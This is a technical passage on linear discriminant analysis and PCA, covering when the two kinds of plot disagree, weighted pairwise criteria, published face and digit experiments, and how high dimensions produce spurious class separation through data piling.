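The $C$ class means lie in a flat space of at most $C-1$ dimensions, just as three points always lie in a plane. PCA on the means with $C-1$ axes keeps all of that space. The $C-1$ discriminant axes therefore preserve every Mahalanobis distance between class means exactly, if the software scales each axis to a within-class variance of one.

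Individual points mostly lie outside the space of the means, and LDA discards the part of their position that sticks out of it. Call the length of that part $r$, and let $y$ and $y_c$ be the LDA coordinates of the point and of the mean of class $c$. By Pythagoras' theorem,

$$D(x,\mu_c)^2=\lVert y-y_c\rVert^2+r^2 .$$

The discarded $r^2$ is the same for every class, so it can't affect which class mean is nearest.

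If every class has a Gaussian distribution and they all share one covariance matrix, nothing about the label is lost at all. The density of class $c$ at $x$ is then a constant times $e^{-D(x,\mu_c)^2/2}$, with the same constant for each class. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $x$ belongs to class $c$ is its density times the frequency $\pi_c$ of the class, divided by the sum of these products over all classes. Every term contains the factor $e^{-r^2/2}$, which cancels:

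$$P(c\mid x)=\frac{\pi_c\,e^{-\lVert y-y_c\rVert^2/2}}{\sum_k\pi_k\,e^{-\lVert y-y_k\rVert^2/2}} .$$

The right-hand side contains only LDA coordinates, so knowing a point's $C-1$ coordinates lets you predict its class exactly as well as knowing all 784 pixels or all 4,096 activation entries.

In the running example, the points (4.5, 0.25) and (−4.5, 0.5) are nine units apart, but LDA's projection loses this distance because both have the coordinate 0.375 on the discriminant axis. If the classes are Gaussian, the projection does preserve the odds of class membership, which for both points are 20 to 1 in favour of the class with mean (1,1).

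Zhang and Yeung state the two-class version of this result in *Worst-Case Linear Discriminant Analysis*. If the classes are Gaussian and share a covariance, LDA is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no classifier has a lower error rate. The 2.1% error rate in the running example is therefore the lowest any classifier could achieve, including a neural network with access to both coordinates.

### Unequal spreads and equal means

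LDA uses only the class means and the pooled within-class covariance. Suppose the classes in the running example had different horizontal variances, 17.75 for the class with mean (1,1) and 0.25 for the other. The average is still 9, so $S_W$, the discriminant axis and $d'$ do not change. But the horizontal position now gives a lot of information about the label. A point at (5, 0) is horizontally less than one standard deviation from the first class's mean and twelve from the second's, so it almost certainly belongs to the first class. The shared-covariance formula gives that class a probability of only 75%. When the covariances are unequal, the best boundary between two Gaussian classes is generally curved, and no single axis holds all the information about the label.

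If the classes share a mean, $S_B$ is zero and every direction scores zero, even if the classes are easy to tell apart. Suppose one class has a standard deviation of 1 and another has a standard deviation of 10, both centred on zero. A rule that assigns points within about 2.2 of zero to the narrow class misclassifies only 10% of points, but LDA can't use this difference in spread. In a real sample the two class averages will differ slightly by chance, so the software still returns an axis, which reflects that chance difference.

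How much these failures matter depends on the data. Mardia tested whether the measurements of each iris species look Gaussian, using measures of skewness and tail weight, and found no significant departure at the 5% level. The species do not share a covariance, however, since petal length has a standard deviation of 0.17 cm in setosa and 0.55 cm in virginica. A classifier using only the first discriminant axis still put only 2 of the 150 flowers in the wrong species. The axis was fitted to those same 150 flowers, which makes the result look slightly better than it is, but the species means are so far apart that the shape of each species' distribution hardly affects the classification.

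### Distances on an LDA plot

Changing units can transform a PCA plot. An LDA plot stays the same under any invertible linear change of the data, which includes changes of unit, standardising, rotation and shearing. Suppose a matrix $A$ turns each point $x$ into $Ax$. For two classes, $S_W$ becomes $AS_WA^\top$ and $m$ becomes $Am$, so the new axis is

$$(AS_WA^\top)^{-1}Am=(A^\top)^{-1}S_W^{-1}m=(A^\top)^{-1}w ,$$

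and the new coordinate of a point is $w^\top A^{-1}Ax=w^\top x$, the same as the old one. The argument for several classes is similar. In the running example $d'$ on PC1 depended heavily on the scaling, but on the discriminant axis it is always 4.06.

This is convenient because nobody has to decide how to weigh centimetres against grams, but it also means that an LDA plot carries no information about distances in the original data. Multiplying every horizontal coordinate in the running example by 1,000 moves the two points from nine units apart to 9,000 apart but doesn't change the plot. A wide gap between two classes on an LDA plot means that the gap is many times the within-class spread in that direction, though it may be tiny in the original units.

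The shape of the clouds on an LDA plot needs the same caution, because the usual scaling makes the average within-class cloud round. A reader therefore can't conclude from the plot that the classes are compact and evenly spread in the original data.

The invariance holds only for unmodified LDA. When $S_W$ has no inverse, two common remedies are to run PCA first or to add a small constant to the diagonal of $S_W$. Both depend on the units of the features, so the resulting LDA plot does too.

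### Ten classes on two axes

Everything that LDA preserves, it preserves with all $C-1$ axes. Ten classes need nine, and a flat plot shows two. The software picks the two with the largest $\lambda$, which are the first two principal components of the class means in the rescaled space, and this choice has the weakness of PCA. Zhang and Yeung rewrite the between-class covariance as a sum over pairs of classes,

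$$S_B=\frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_i\sum_j n_in_j(\mu_i-\mu_j)(\mu_i-\mu_j)^\top ,$$

which shows that LDA maximises the average squared distance between class means. A pair that is already 20 standard deviations apart counts 25 times as much as a pair that is 4 apart, although only the second pair has any real risk of confusion.

A two-dimensional LDA plot can merge classes that are well separated in the full space. Suppose there are six equally common classes in three dimensions. In the rescaled space, classes A, B, C and D form a column, with means at −6, −2, 2 and 6 on the third coordinate and zero on the other two. The mean of class E is 20 units from the origin along the first coordinate, and the mean of class F is 20 units from it along the second. Neighbours in the column are 4 standard deviations apart, so if the classes are Gaussian, splitting two neighbours at the midpoint between their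 means misclassifies about 2.3% of their points. The variance of the class means is 66.7 along the direction from E to F, 44.4 along the direction that separates E and F from the rest, and 13.3 along the column. LDA therefore uses the first two of these directions as its plot axes. They hold 89% of the between-class variance, but the means of A, B, C and D fall on the same point in the plot.

A two-dimensional plot with the line from E to F as one axis and the column as the other clearly separates all six classes. LDA does not find this plot, even though the data satisfies all of the method's assumptions. Duin, Loog and Haeb-Umbach (2000) made the general point in *Multi-class Linear Feature Extraction by Nonlinear PCA* that LDA can merge classes even when they are Gaussian with identical covariances.

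Loog, Duin and Haeb-Umbach (2001), in *Multiclass linear dimension reduction by weighted pairwise Fisher criteria*, proposed to change the weight of each pair. Ghojogh and colleagues give the formula for the best-known version. It multiplies the contribution of two classes whose means are a distance $d$ apart by

$$\alpha(d)=\frac{1}{2d^2}\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sqrt2}\right),$$

where erf is the error function, a rescaled form of the area under the Gaussian curve. The formula looks arbitrary until one multiplies it by the pair's squared distance $d^2$. In the rescaled space the result is $\tfrac12-\Phi(-d/2)$, the amount by which a classifier for those two classes beats a coin toss. It can never exceed one half. A pair 4 apart now counts 0.477 and a pair 20 apart counts 0.5, where ordinary LDA gives them 16 and 400.

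| Direction in the six-class example | Ordinary LDA | Weighted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| From E to F | 66.7 | 2.41 |
| E and F against the rest | 44.4 | 1.91 |
| Along the column A, B, C, D | 13.3 | 3.12 |

The column now comes first and the line from E to F second, which gives the good plot. The calculation is no harder than for ordinary LDA, because only $S_B$ changes. PRTools, a pattern recognition toolbox, includes a version of the method and describes it as emphasising the separability of neighbouring classes.

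Reweighting doesn't always work, since two axes may not be enough to separate all the classes. It is also hard to tell from published tests how much reweighting helps a two-dimensional plot. Ghojogh and colleagues compared several weightings on photographs of 20 people, identifying each test photograph by its nearest neighbour in the projection. Ordinary LDA got 92.4% right and the weighting above got 93.9%, but with about 66 test photographs, the difference is one photograph. Zhang and Yeung replaced the average with the worst case, maximising the smallest distance between class means relative to the largest within-class variance. On photographs of 40 people, this lowered the error rate from 15.3% to 4.5%, but they gave ordinary LDA all $C-1$ axes, so the result is weak evidence about plots with two.

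Surineela, Kanakamalla and colleagues (2025) tested two-axis plots in *A Convex formulation for linear discriminant analysis*, using 100 points from five round Gaussian classes in 100 dimensions, with random means and a standard deviation of 20. Classes 2 and 5 mixed on the first two LDA axes. Their own method, which pulls points towards their class mean on the plot while spreading the means over as large a volume as possible, kept all five classes apart. However, part of the overlap under LDA may come from a shortage of data rather than a shortage of axes, because 100 points in 100 dimensions leave $S_W$ without an inverse. The new method's clean separation is also weak evidence, because the plot shows the same points used to fit it.

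Their tests on real data are more informative, because they fitted the axes on one set of points and measured accuracy on another. A classifier gave each test point the majority label of its five nearest neighbours in the projection. The table shows the results for two sets of handwritten digits, USPS and MNIST, and for ISOLET, a set of recordings of spoken letters.

| Dataset | Classes | Two LDA axes | Three LDA axes | Best number of axes |
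|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS | 10 | 54.9% | 70.7% | 83.9% |
| MNIST | 10 | 45.5% | 65.1% | 82.6% |
| ISOLET | 26 | 32.9% | 50.1% | 85.1% |

The last column comes from an earlier paper that used a slightly different procedure, so only the large differences are meaningful. With two axes, more than half of the MNIST digits end up among neighbours of the wrong class. Adding a third axis raises accuracy by about 20 percentage points. A second way of computing LDA gave accuracies within about three percentage points of these for two and three axes. Most of the overlap in a two-axis LDA plot of MNIST therefore comes from leaving out the other seven axes.

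Overlap between two classes on such a plot is therefore poor evidence that the classes are hard to separate. A simple check is to calculate the Mahalanobis distance between each pair of class means in the full space (45 distances for ten classes) and compare it with the distance on the plot. If two classes are far apart in the full space but close on the plot, they separate along an axis that the plot leaves out.

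## When do the two plots disagree?

PCA and LDA choose the same axes if every class spreads equally far in every direction. They disagree when the classes spread widely in a direction that does little to separate their means. The large variance in that direction causes PCA to give it a large weight and LDA to give it a small one.

### When the axes coincide

Suppose the within-class variance is $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Then $S_W=\sigma^2I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and

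$$S_T=\sigma^2I+S_B .$$

Since $S_T=S_B+\sigma^2I$, any eigenvector $v$ of $S_B$ with eigenvalue $\gamma$ satisfies $S_Tv=(\sigma^2+\gamma)v$. Every eigenvalue rises by the same amount, so $S_T$ and $S_B$ have the same eigenvectors in the same order. The differences between the class means and the overall mean span a space that normally has $C-1$ dimensions. $S_B$ has positive eigenvalues in this space and zero eigenvalues in every direction perpendicular to it, so the first $C-1$ principal components span the same space.

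LDA uses the eigenvectors of $S_W^{-1}S_B$. Here that matrix is $S_B/\sigma^2$, which also has the same eigenvectors as $S_B$, in the same order. So both methods choose the same subspace and, unless two eigenvalues are equal, the same axes within it. Their plots differ only in scale and perhaps by a mirror reflection.

*Isotropic PCA and Affine-Invariant Clustering* (Brubaker and Vempala, 2008) credits Vempala and Wang with this result for round Gaussian classes. The result explains why PCA can help find clusters without labels. If ten round classes in 784 dimensions have a standard deviation of one in each direction, a typical point lies about 28 units from its class mean, because 784 squared deviations averaging about one add up to 28². After projection onto the first nine principal components, the point lies only about 3 units from its class mean, while the distances between the class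 means stay the same.

The PCA and LDA plots can be identical and still mislead. In the six-class example from the previous section, every class is round in the rescaled space, so PCA in that space picks the same two axes as LDA and merges the same four classes.

### An exact condition for two classes

PCA and LDA can agree even when the classes aren't round. For two classes that share a covariance, PC1 is the discriminant axis exactly when the mean difference $m$ is an eigenvector of $S_W$ and the total variance along $m$ is larger than along any other principal component (Radojičić, Nordhausen and Virta, 2021, *Large-Sample Properties of Blind Estimation of the Linear Discriminant Using Projection Pursuit*).

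To see why $m$ must be an eigenvector, write $\beta$ for the product of the two class frequencies, which is ¼ if the classes are equally common. Then $S_T=S_W+\beta mm^\top$, and multiplying the discriminant axis $w=S_W^{-1}m$ by $S_T$ gives

$$S_Tw=m+\beta(m^\top w)\,m ,$$

which is a multiple of $m$. If $w$ is a principal component, $S_Tw$ is also a multiple of $w$, so $w$ must point along $m$. That happens only if $S_W^{-1}$ keeps the direction of $m$.

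The variance condition limits how much the classes can spread in other directions. Let $\phi$ be the within-class variance along $m$. For two equally common classes, the total variance along $m$ is $\phi(1+d'^2/4)$, and the variance in perpendicular directions is all within-class. PC1 is therefore the discriminant axis as long as no perpendicular direction has a within-class variance above $\phi(1+d'^2/4)$. This limit is $2\phi$ for classes 2 standard deviations apart, $5\phi$ for classes 4 apart, and $26\phi$ for classes 10 apart.

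Beyond this limit, PC1 turns by 90 degrees and the class means coincide on it. Radojičić and colleagues give an example very close to this case. The class means are 5 units apart vertically, the within-class variance is 1 vertically and 10 horizontally, and 30% of the points belong to one class. The gap between the means raises the total vertical variance to 6.25, which is still less than the horizontal variance of 10, so PC1 is almost horizontal. The separation $d'$ is 0.13 on PC1 and 5.02 on the discriminant axis.

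A two-dimensional PCA plot of this data would still separate the two classes, because PC2 is almost vertical. In a latent space with thousands of dimensions, such a plot leaves out the class direction if just two other directions have more variance.

### How the disagreement grows

In the running example, the mean difference points along the diagonal and is not an eigenvector of $S_W$. The angle between PC1 and the discriminant axis therefore increases gradually as the horizontal spread grows. The table varies the within-class horizontal standard deviation and keeps everything else fixed. A value of 3 gives the running example.

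| Horizontal standard deviation | Angle between PC1 and discriminant axis | Error on PC1 | Error on mean difference | Error on discriminant axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0° | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 41° | 5.5% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 72° | 26.6% | 16.6% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 82° | 35.5% | 25.5% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 89° | 46.0% | 42.1% | 2.3% |

When the horizontal standard deviation is 0.5, the classes are round and all three axes are the same. As the horizontal spread grows, the error on PC1 approaches 50%. The error on the discriminant axis never rises above 2.3%, because the class means stay four standard deviations apart vertically and LDA can always use that separation.

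The weights explain the differences in the running example. PC1 gives the horizontal coordinate about nine times the weight of the vertical one, the mean difference weights them equally, and LDA gives the horizontal coordinate only 1/36 of the vertical weight. Like LDA, PC2 relies mostly on the vertical coordinate, but it has to be perpendicular to PC1. This makes its horizontal weight small and negative, while the best weight is small and positive, so PC2 has a higher error than the discriminant axis.

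### Which components separate the classes?

A common practice is to run PCA, keep the components with the largest variance and look for groups in those. Chang (1983), in *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture of Two Multivariate Normal Distributions*, proved that this is not justified in general. Jolliffe gives the quantity that ranks the components correctly, which is the squared gap between the class means on a component divided by the component's variance. Multiplied by $\beta$, it is the between-class share of the variance on component $k$:

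$$b_k=\frac{\beta\,(v_k^\top m)^2}{\lambda_k},\qquad d_k'^2=\frac{b_k}{\beta(1-b_k)} .$$

The second formula follows because the within-class variance is $\lambda_k$ minus the between-class variance. A larger share always means a larger separation. Because $\lambda_k$ is in the denominator, a high-variance component ranks well only if the gap is wide.

The principal components are uncorrelated over the whole dataset, so these shares add up. The best axis in the plane of PC1 and PC2 has a share of $b_1+b_2$, and the discriminant axis, which is the best axis in the full space, has the sum of all the shares. In the running example, PC1's 12% and PC2's 68% add up to the discriminant axis's 80%. Anyone with labelled data can use this to check a PCA plot. If $b_1+b_2$ is far below the sum over all components, the plot leaves out most of the difference between the classes.

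Chang constructed an example with 15 variables in which the first and last principal components hold the information that distinguishes the groups, one of which contains 20% of the points. Scrucca (2015), in *Dimension reduction for model-based clustering*, drew 300 points from this distribution. A plot of the first two components showed no clusters, but a plot of the first and last did.

For the covariance matrix that Chang specified, differences between the classes account for about 43% of the variance on PC1 and 51% on PC15, and the 13 components in between add almost nothing. PC1 alone separates the groups by 2.2 standard deviations and PC15 alone by 2.5, so the groups overlap on both. The right weighted sum of the two separates them by 9.9 standard deviations, because the deviations within each group are strongly correlated across PC1 and PC15 and nearly cancel in that sum. PC15 has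 only about 1% of the total variance, so almost any rule for choosing components by variance would drop it.

This also happens in real data. Jolliffe describes satellite measurements in seven spectral bands, where the seventh component accounts for less than 0.1% of the variance but is important for distinguishing types of land cover. He advises some caution with such components, because estimates that depend on them can be very imprecise.

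### Finding the discriminant axis without labels

Other methods can find the discriminant axis without labels, so missing labels alone don't explain PCA's failures. Radojičić and colleagues study one such method, projection pursuit, which searches for directions in which the projected data least resembles a single Gaussian. One measure of this is kurtosis, the average fourth power of deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance, which equals 3 for a Gaussian.

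Take two equally common Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, and scale their projection to a total variance of one. If the between-class share is $b$, each coordinate is $\pm\sqrt b$ plus Gaussian noise with variance $1-b$, so the kurtosis is

$$b^2+6b(1-b)+3(1-b)^2=3-2b^2 .$$

The direction with the lowest kurtosis therefore has the largest between-class share, so it is the discriminant axis. In the running example, the kurtosis is 2.97 on PC1, 2.07 on PC2 and 1.71 on the discriminant axis. PCA misses this axis because it maximises variance, and two separate groups can have the same variance as one wide group.

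Projection pursuit needs much more data than LDA. For classes about 2.2 standard deviations apart, Radojičić and colleagues put its efficiency at around 15% of LDA's, so it needs six to seven times as many points to find the axis with the same precision. Kurtosis also can't identify the axis when the classes split about 21 to 79, because every projection then has a kurtosis of 3. Radojičić and colleagues recommend combining it with skewness, a measure of asymmetry, which can identify the axis at that ratio but not when the classes are equally common.

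Brubaker and Vempala use a different method for a case they call parallel pancakes, in which two classes are wide in every direction except the one that separates them. They first rescale the data to have total variance one in every direction, so PCA can no longer rank the directions. They then give more weight to points near the centre and recalculate the mean and principal components. They prove that this recovers two Gaussian classes whenever a flat boundary separates them well enough.

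### Lighting and identity in photographs of faces

In the classic comparison of PCA and LDA on real data, Belhumeur and colleagues tried to recognise people under changing light. For a matte surface without shadows, the brightness of a pixel is $a\,n^\top s$, where $a$ is the fraction of light the surface reflects, $n$ is the direction it faces, and $s$ is a three-number vector giving the direction and strength of the light. Only $s$ changes when the lamp moves, so all photographs of one face from a fixed viewpoint lie in a three-dimensional subspace. Real faces cast shadows on themselves, so they fit this model only roughly, but lighting still puts a lot of within-class variance into a few directions.

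The first experiment used photographs of five people from a Harvard database in which the direction of the light varied systematically. Belhumeur and colleagues cropped the photographs inside the outline of the head, then fitted the projections to 30 of them lit from within 15 degrees of the camera axis. They projected the photographs lit from 30 and 45 degrees and identified each by its nearest neighbour among the projected training images.

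| Projection | Axes | Error at 30° | Error at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 4 | 31.1% | 47.7% |
| PCA | 10 | 4.4% | 41.5% |
| PCA without the first three components | 10 | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| PCA, all components | 29 | 0% | 33.9% |
| LDA | 4 | 0% | 4.6% |

With the light at 45 degrees, PCA with ten axes misidentified 27 of the 65 photographs, and LDA with four axes misidentified three. Dropping the first three principal components reduced PCA's errors to 18, which suggests that those components mostly captured variation in lighting. Belhumeur and colleagues doubt that they captured only lighting. If they are right, dropping the components also removes information about identity.

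PCA with all 29 components preserves every distance between the 30 training photographs, but it still misidentified a third of the test photographs. Differences in lighting kept their full size and often outweighed differences between people. LDA shrinks the directions in which photographs of the same person vary, so lighting has much less effect on which photograph is nearest.

With only 30 photographs, $S_W$ has no inverse, so Belhumeur and colleagues first used PCA to reduce the photographs to 25 dimensions, then used LDA to find four axes in that space. Each LDA axis is therefore a weighted sum of the 25 principal components. Together, those components kept enough information to identify the people, but a plot of PC1 and PC2 would show only a small part of it.

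The second experiment used 160 photographs of 16 people from a Yale database, with different expressions, lamp positions and glasses. Belhumeur and colleagues removed one photograph at a time, fitted the projection to the others and tried to identify the person in the removed photograph. They used 30 axes for PCA after testing how the number of axes affected its error.

| Projection | Axes | Error, close crop | Error, full face |
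|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 30 | 24.4% | 19.4% |
| PCA without the first three components | 30 | 15.3% | 10.8% |
| LDA | 15 | 7.3% | 0.6% |

The close crop is the fairer test because the full-face pictures included the outline of the head against a plain background, and LDA gave the pixels along that outline a large weight. Belhumeur and colleagues expected much worse results on full faces if the background or hairstyles had varied, possibly worse than on the close crop. LDA finds whatever distinguishes the classes in the data it is fitted to, which may not distinguish them in other data.

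A third experiment labelled photographs by whether the person wore glasses, instead of by who the person was. It used 36 photographs, half of them with glasses, and left all photographs of a person out of the training data when classifying that person. PCA with ten axes had an error rate of 52.6%, about the same as guessing, because it put most photographs in the same class. LDA with one axis, fitted to the new labels, had an error rate of 5.3%.

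Etemad and Chellappa (1997), in *Discriminant analysis for recognition of human face images*, give a general reason to expect these results. Human faces share a similar overall structure, so the features that tell people apart may account for little of the variance. Belhumeur and colleagues' experiments support this, but they used only a few hundred photographs and made no claim about much larger databases.

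### Handwritten digits and other datasets

The face experiments used between one and 30 axes, but an example in the documentation of the software library scikit-learn tests two-dimensional plots directly. *Dimensionality Reduction with Neighborhood Components Analysis* fits two axes to half of about 1,800 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and classifies the other half by their three nearest neighbours on the plot. The accuracy is 52% with PCA and 66% with LDA. A third linear method, which uses the labels to search directly for axes on which nearest neighbours belong to the same class, reaches 70%.

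The 14-point gap between PCA and LDA is much larger than chance would explain with about 900 test images, but the code standardises every pixel first, which may make the PCA plot worse.

LDA does not always give better classification than PCA. *Dimension Reduction with Non-degrading Generalization* (Hartono, 2015) compared the two methods on 12 datasets, using nearest neighbours on two axes (or one LDA axis if there were two classes) and testing on held-out data. The table shows five of the datasets.

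| Dataset | Dimensions | Points per dimension | PCA error | LDA error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2,508 | 0.3 | 30.3% | 45.3% |
| MNIST digits (subset) | 784 | 3 | 61.2% | 81.0% |
| ISOLET spoken letters | 617 | 10 | 74.3% | 57.2% |
| Irises | 4 | 38 | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Balance | 4 | 156 | 46.7% | 9.8% |

The two plots are about equally good on the iris data, because the species differ most along the direction in which the flowers vary most. LDA did clearly better on two of the seven datasets not shown, and the methods were within two percentage points of each other on the other five.

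The Balance dataset is close to a pure case of disagreement. It contains all 625 combinations of two weights and two distances on a balance scale, each from 1 to 5, labelled by which side goes down or whether the scale balances. Because every combination occurs once, the total variance is the same in every direction. PCA therefore has no basis for choosing an axis, and its plot depends on which points happen to be held out. Across the ten test rounds, PCA's error had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, compared with under 4 for LDA.

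LDA did clearly worse than PCA on Music and MNIST, the two datasets with the fewest points per dimension. On MNIST, this is probably because about 2,250 training images are too few to estimate how 784 pixels vary together within each class. A shortage of axes can't be the main reason, since LDA's error stayed high even with all nine. Raschka's *What is the difference between LDA and PCA for dimensionality reduction?* cites a study by Martinez and Kak (2001) in which PCA also tended to beat LDA when there were few images per class.

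## Can an LDA plot show separate classes where there are none?

Yes, it can. If the data has at least as many dimensions as points, some axis almost always separates the classes perfectly, even if the labels were assigned by tossing a coin. In Hartono's tests, a shortage of data increased LDA's error on held-out data, but it makes the classes look further apart on the points used to fit the axes.

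### Data piling

However the four points (0,0,0), (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (0,1,1) are labelled, LDA can find an axis on which all the points in each class project to the same position. There are three ways to split the points into two pairs, and each coordinate separates one of those splits perfectly. For example, the third coordinate is 0 for the first two points and 1 for the other two. An axis also exists for every split of one point against three. For example, the sum of the coordinates is 0 for (0,0,0) and 2 for each of the others.

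The same thing happens with more points if there are enough dimensions. Suppose $n$ points belong to $C$ classes. The deviations of the $n_c$ points in one class from their mean add up to zero, so the last deviation is determined by the others, and the class spreads in at most $n_c-1$ dimensions. Over all the classes, the within-class spread occupies at most $n-C$ dimensions, so $S_W$ has rank at most $n-C$ and has no inverse if the number of dimensions $d$ is larger than that.

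Along any direction perpendicular to every point's deviation from its class mean, each point has the same coordinate as that mean. Unless the $n$ points are affinely dependent, they span $n-1$ dimensions after centring. The deviations within the $C$ classes span $n-C$ of these, leaving $C-1$, the maximum number of LDA axes. On those axes, each class collapses to a single, distinct point. This doesn't depend on what the labels mean, so it also happens with random labels.

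Statisticians call this data piling. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) traces the idea to Marron and colleagues (2007) and gives the same threshold, $d\ge n-1$. Fisher's criterion divides by zero on such an axis, so unmodified LDA has no finite answer. A linear probe fitted by least squares has the same problem, because it has more weights than labels and so can fit every label exactly.

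Many directions can pile the data. Kim, Ahn and Jung (2022), in *Double Data Piling for Heterogeneous Covariance Models*, study the one that puts the two piles furthest apart, and note that new points generally do not pile up when projected onto it. Lu and Qiao (2015), in *Sparse Fisher's Linear Discriminant Analysis for Partially Labeled Data*, explain that chance features of the training sample determine the direction, so a classifier based on it does worse on new data.

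Piling can also occur when the classes really do differ. Kim and colleagues analyse data in which nearly every variable contributes to the difference between two classes, so the distance between the class means keeps growing as variables are added. If no small set of directions dominates the variance, new points also pile up in the limit, and the axis classifies them perfectly. A plot of the training points looks the same whether or not the classes differ.

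### The gap between two random groups

The mean difference is a simpler axis than LDA's, and it shows how large an accidental gap can be. Draw two groups of $n_c$ points each from the same round cloud, with variance $\sigma^2$ in every one of $d$ dimensions. Each entry of a group's mean has variance $\sigma^2/n_c$, so each entry of the difference $m$ between the two means has variance $2\sigma^2/n_c$. The squared length of $m$ adds up $d$ such entries:

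$$\lVert m\rVert^2\approx\frac{2d\sigma^2}{n_c},\qquad\text{so}\qquad d'\approx\frac{\lVert m\rVert}{\sigma}=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n_c}} .$$

The second step holds because the standard deviation within each group along $m$ is still $\sigma$. With 4,096-dimensional activations and 50 tokens per group, the apparent separation is $\sqrt{163.84}=12.8$ standard deviations. If two real Gaussian classes were that far apart, fewer than one point in ten billion would fall on the wrong side of the midpoint between them. New points from the two groups would show almost no gap on the same axis, because both groups come from one cloud.

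The gap appears because every training point helps to choose the axis. A training point $x$ enters its own group's mean with weight $1/n_c$, so its product with $m$ contains the term $\lVert x\rVert^2/n_c$, which is absent for a new point. This term is about $4{,}096/50=81.9$ when $\sigma=1$. Dividing it by the length of $m$ gives a shift of 6.4 towards the point's own side, half of the 12.8 gap.

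| Dimensions | 50 points per group | 500 points per group | 5,000 points per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (8 × 8 pixels) | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 784 (28 × 28 pixels) | 5.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 4,096 (LLaMa-7B activations) | 12.8 | 4.0 | 1.3 |

LDA makes the separation look even stronger. With 50 points per group in 4,096 dimensions, the within-class deviations span 98 dimensions, and LDA can project the points onto the part of $m$ that lies outside them. That part is still about 12.6 standard deviations long, so the projection keeps almost the whole gap between the groups while removing all visible spread within each one.

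A real difference between the classes hardly changes the plot. If the true means are 4 standard deviations apart, the measured mean difference has a length of about $\sqrt{16+163.84}=13.4$, compared with 12.8 for identical classes. Most of that length is noise, so the axis points well away from the true difference, and the class means of new points are only $16/13.4=1.2$ standard deviations apart along it. A classifier using this axis misclassifies about 28% of new points, against 2.3% with the best possible axis.

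Real data rarely has the same variance in every direction. If the noise has covariance $S$, the squared length of $m$ is about $2\,\mathrm{tr}(S)/n_c$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(S)$ is the sum of the variances. The noise tilts $m$ towards the directions with the most variance, so the variance along $m$ is not the average one but about $\mathrm{tr}(S^2)/\mathrm{tr}(S)$. Dividing the first by the second gives

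$$d'\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\,d_{\text{eff}}}{n_c}},\qquad d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,S)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(S^2)} .$$

The effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$ equals $d$ if all variances are equal and approaches 1 if a single direction dominates. Suppose ten of the 4,096 directions have variance 100 and the rest have variance 1. The effective dimension is then about 249, and the apparent gap with 50 points per group falls from 12.8 to about 3.2. *The evolution of the vestibular apparatus in apes and humans*, a study of inner-ear shapes, likewise notes that strong covariance among the variables in biological measurements greatly reduces spurious grouping.

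The effective dimension applies to projection onto the mean difference but not to unmodified LDA. LDA first rescales every direction to the same within-class spread, so uneven variances no longer protect against false separation.

### More points than dimensions

Data piling stops once there are enough points for $S_W$ to have an inverse, but the exaggeration fades slowly. Wang and Jiang (2018), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, work out how much accuracy LDA loses when $n$ and $d$ are both large, for two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance. Write $y=d/n$ and let $\Delta$ be the true separation. For equally large classes, the error on new points approaches

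$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sqrt{\Delta^2+4y}}\sqrt{1-y}\right).$$

The term $4y$ comes from estimating the class means, and the factor $\sqrt{1-y}$ comes from estimating the covariance. Both increase the error, which would be $\Phi(-\Delta/2)$ with perfect estimates.

By contrast, the separation on the training points is too large. LDA divides by estimated variances, some of which are small only by chance, so the inverse of the estimated covariance matrix is too large on average, by a factor of about $1/(1-y)$. The apparent separation is therefore about $\sqrt{(\Delta^2+4y)/(1-y)}$. The table compares random labels, for which $\Delta=0$, with classes that really are 4 standard deviations apart.

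| Points per dimension | Random labels: apparent $d'$ | Real classes: apparent $d'$ | Real classes: $d'$ on new points | Real classes: error on new points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.0% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 4.0% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 9.1% |
| 1.11 | 6.0 | 14.0 | 1.1 | 28.4% |

The last row has the widest gap between classes in the training plot, 14 standard deviations, but its axis separates new points the least, by about one standard deviation.

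The results get even worse when there are fewer points than dimensions. Wang and Jiang credit Bickel and Levina (2004) with showing that LDA approaches random guessing as $d/n$ grows without limit. *Fast rate of convergence in high dimensional linear discriminant analysis* (Girard, 2009) proves a lower bound on how far LDA's error exceeds the lowest possible error. The bound holds for every sample with $d>n$ when LDA uses a generalised inverse, which leaves out the directions where $S_W$ is zero. For two classes one standard deviation apart and four times as many dimensions as points, LDA's error is at least 5.3 percentage points above the lowest possible error of 30.9%. The bound is loose for well-separated classes, but it shows that LDA does not reach the lowest possible error with more data if the number of dimensions grows in proportion.

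### Experiments with random labels and invented groups

*So you think you can PLS-DA?* (Ruiz-Perez, Guan and colleagues, 2020) tests partial least squares discriminant analysis (PLS-DA), a related method popular for gene and metabolite data. The first PLS-DA axis maximises the covariance between the projected data and the labels. With two classes, that axis points along the difference between the class means, so the gap formula above applies directly.

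They drew points from uniform noise and labelled them at random. As they lowered the number of samples per feature in four steps, the two groups looked increasingly separate. They measured the real error with cross-validation, which repeatedly removes some of the points, fits the axis to the rest and classifies the removed ones. The middle column of the table gives the gap that the formula predicts for two groups of equal size.

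| Samples to features | Predicted apparent gap | Cross-validated error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 : 1 | 1.4 | 53% |
| 1 : 2 | 2.8 | 53% |
| 1 : 20 | 8.9 | 50% |
| 1 : 200 | 28.3 | 48% |

The error stays at chance throughout. Ruiz-Perez and colleagues point out that real datasets can be more extreme than their last row, since studies with 50 samples and 50,000 genes are common.

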